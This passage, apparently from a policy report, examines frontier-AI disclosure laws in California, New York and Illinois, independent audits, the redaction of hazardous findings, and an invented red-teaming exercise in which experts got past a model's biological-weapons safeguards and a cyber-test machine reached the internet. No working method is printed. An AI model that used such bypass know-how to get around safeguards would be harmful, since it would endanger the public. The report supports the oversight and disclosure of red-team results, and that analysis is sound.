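California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires more public disclosure. It puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can include these summaries in a system card.

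Under the law's definition of catastrophic risk, a developer may disregard information from its model only if people can already find it in much the same form somewhere other than another foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A company therefore can't argue that its new model provides no uplift because last year's model gave the same answer. This prevents a gradual increase in danger that could go unnoticed if testers compared each new model only with earlier ones.

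California lets developers redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

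These duties apply only to redactions, so a company that writes a thin summary has nothing to redact and, on the law's plain wording, nothing to explain. The five-year rule could encourage thin summaries, because a developer has to store a hazardous detail for five years if it puts the detail in its report and then redacts it, but not if it never wrote the detail down.

California also has something like a private tier. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

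New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version largely follows California's approach, including on redaction. Neither state requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An early draft of California's SB 53 would have required them every year from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed.

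Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the act's redaction rules are much like California's, with the same duty to justify each redaction and keep the original for five years. Large developers must also provide their summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make it easier to compare companies.

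From 1 January 2028, large developers will need an independent audit every year. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, they must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what they publish. Someone outside the company will therefore be able to see the redacted material, which makes the audit close to a compulsory form of the attestation that McCaslin and colleagues propose. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report.

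The law firm Crowell & Moring writes that auditors will examine the model's risks and safeguards, while Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, describes an audit of compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks. On Wilson Sonsini's narrower reading, an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its framework without assessing whether the framework was any good. That would be less reassuring than it sounds, because *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the twelve frameworks it reviewed a median score of 18 per cent. The highest score, Anthropic's, was only 34 per cent. Many of the frameworks contain phrases such as "may consider", which a company can hardly violate.

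Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process and to send monthly updates to any employee who makes a report. An employee who believes that a redaction hides an embarrassing result could use the process without waiting for the annual audit.

### Voluntary reviews

Under the White House accord of September 2026, external assessments go to independent committees of the companies' boards. A board committee can overrule the product team, so this may do some good inside a company. But the accord is voluntary, and outsiders can't use a report that stays with the board to check the company's claims.

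The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are also voluntary, and more informative so far. METR published its disagreement with one of the company's conclusions, one that an auditor checking only compliance might never have considered. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits and OpenAI with strong external testing. It also urges Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and OpenAI to end its leaders' ability to override its Safety Advisory Group.

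Anthropic chooses its reviewers, decides what they can access and could end the arrangement, whereas an Illinois developer will not be able to cancel its audit because the previous one was unfavorable. The best arrangement would legally require developers to admit a reviewer and give that reviewer a brief wide enough to question the company's conclusions. No American state yet clearly requires both.

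### When secrecy is convenient

Critics suspect that companies sometimes call information hazardous when it is merely valuable or embarrassing. The suspicion is reasonable, because the company that decides what is too dangerous to publish also benefits from withholding it. McCaslin and colleagues note that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests. Unlike those companies, an AI developer can claim that publishing the truth would help terrorists, and outsiders can't easily disprove the claim without seeing the material.

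The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers in question, lists misuse, proprietary concerns and attention hazards together as reasons for keeping biological training data private. The list is candid, and all three reasons may be true, but when a developer gives them together, outsiders can't tell whether it would keep the data private for safety alone. Samadi (2026) observes in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that companies now answer publicly for their models partly through system cards, even when outsiders can't see the evidence most critical to decisions.

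Developers can have strong reasons to withhold information. Weapons information can do irreversible harm, and a company can't demonstrate that a document is dangerous by publishing it. A developer may also be right to protect a trade secret. When Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on AI research, it openly gave commercial reasons, so readers could decide how much weight to give METR's conclusion. They could not have done this if the company had called the same details a security risk.

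Some details of a red-teaming exercise would plainly help an attacker, such as a working method for getting past safeguards, but the number of testers, their hours, the pass mark, the level of agreement between graders and the date the results arrived would not. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* says that evaluators should be more specific about whom their tests are meant to represent. If a company leaves out harmless details like these and cites information hazards, the reader should suspect poor testing or a result the company did not like.

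Comparing what the company withheld with what it published can also reveal selective reporting. If a system card includes a redacted example of the model refusing a dangerous request but no redacted example of it answering one, safety can't explain the difference, because the hazard is the same once the details are removed. Reporting results only for the version with safeguards is also selective, because it makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

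A developer that withholds information for a genuine reason can usually say which category of information it removed, let an independent party read the removed material, and set a date for reconsidering the decision. A developer that does none of this may still have a genuine reason, but readers have no way to tell whether it does.

### Eight findings from the invented exercise

The developer in the invented exercise sorts its findings as follows.

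| Finding | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The helpful-only model gave substantial help in six of eight attempts, against two of eight with search alone | Public | Readers need it to judge the release decision, and it contains no technical detail |
| After the repair, the experts failed in all 60 attempts to get substantial help. The true success rate could still be up to about 5 per cent if the attempts were independent, or up to about 15 per cent if each biologist kept repeating similar approaches | Public | The developer is claiming that the safeguards work, so outsiders should be able to check the claim |
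| The exercise did not cover chemical weapons, novel weapons or acquiring materials, and the cyber tests stopped after 139 of 300 runs | Public | Otherwise readers may assume that the developer tested everything |
| A machine in the cyber test could reach the internet until a second firm noticed | Public, once the contractor's other clients have checked their own tests | Someone has closed the connection, so the only remaining cost is embarrassment |
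| How much the model helped with each of the six tested steps | Trusted networks | It would show an attacker where the model is most useful |
| How the specialists got the best work out of the helpful-only model | Trusted networks, with the hours public | Other testers could use the methods, but so could attackers |
| Which two steps the developer considered too hazardous to test | Private, shared with a government institute | It would draw attention to the most dangerous part of the work |
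| How the specialists got past the release candidate's safeguards | Trusted networks for now | This is the hard case |

It is hard to decide whether to publish, share in confidence or withhold the method for getting past the safeguards, because the developer has already fixed the weakness. Under the Forum's guidance, the developer could now share the method more widely. Independent researchers could then test whether the fix holds, and anyone who suspected the developer of hiding an embarrassing failure could see what had happened.

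But the repair may be incomplete, since even 60 failed attempts are consistent with a success rate of several per cent. Other companies' models may have the same weakness, and publishing the method would expose them immediately. The developer would be the least likely to suffer from this, so it is a poor judge of when publication is safe.

The developer therefore publishes that experts succeeded in four of eight attempts on the earlier version, and that it has since repaired the safeguards. After its lawyer has checked the export rules, it sends the method to other developers and a government institute. It announces that it will publish the method in 12 months. Only an outside reviewer, a biosecurity non-profit that does no other work for the developer, can postpone that date.

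The same reviewer provides the attestation. It must start soon, because the developer plans to delete the answers a month after the release decision. The developer first proposes that the reviewer regrade a random eight of the 24 original attempts. If the graders had misjudged three of the 24, the chance that the sample would miss all three is

(16/24) × (15/23) × (14/22) ≈ 0.28

Finding no errors in a sample would therefore be weak evidence that the grading was sound. Regrading all 24 attempts, at 48 minutes each, would take one expert about 19 hours, or 4 per cent of the 480 hours the developer has already paid for. The developer agrees to have them all regraded. The published statement lists what the reviewer read and reports that the reviewer disagreed with the graders on one attempt and did not test the model.
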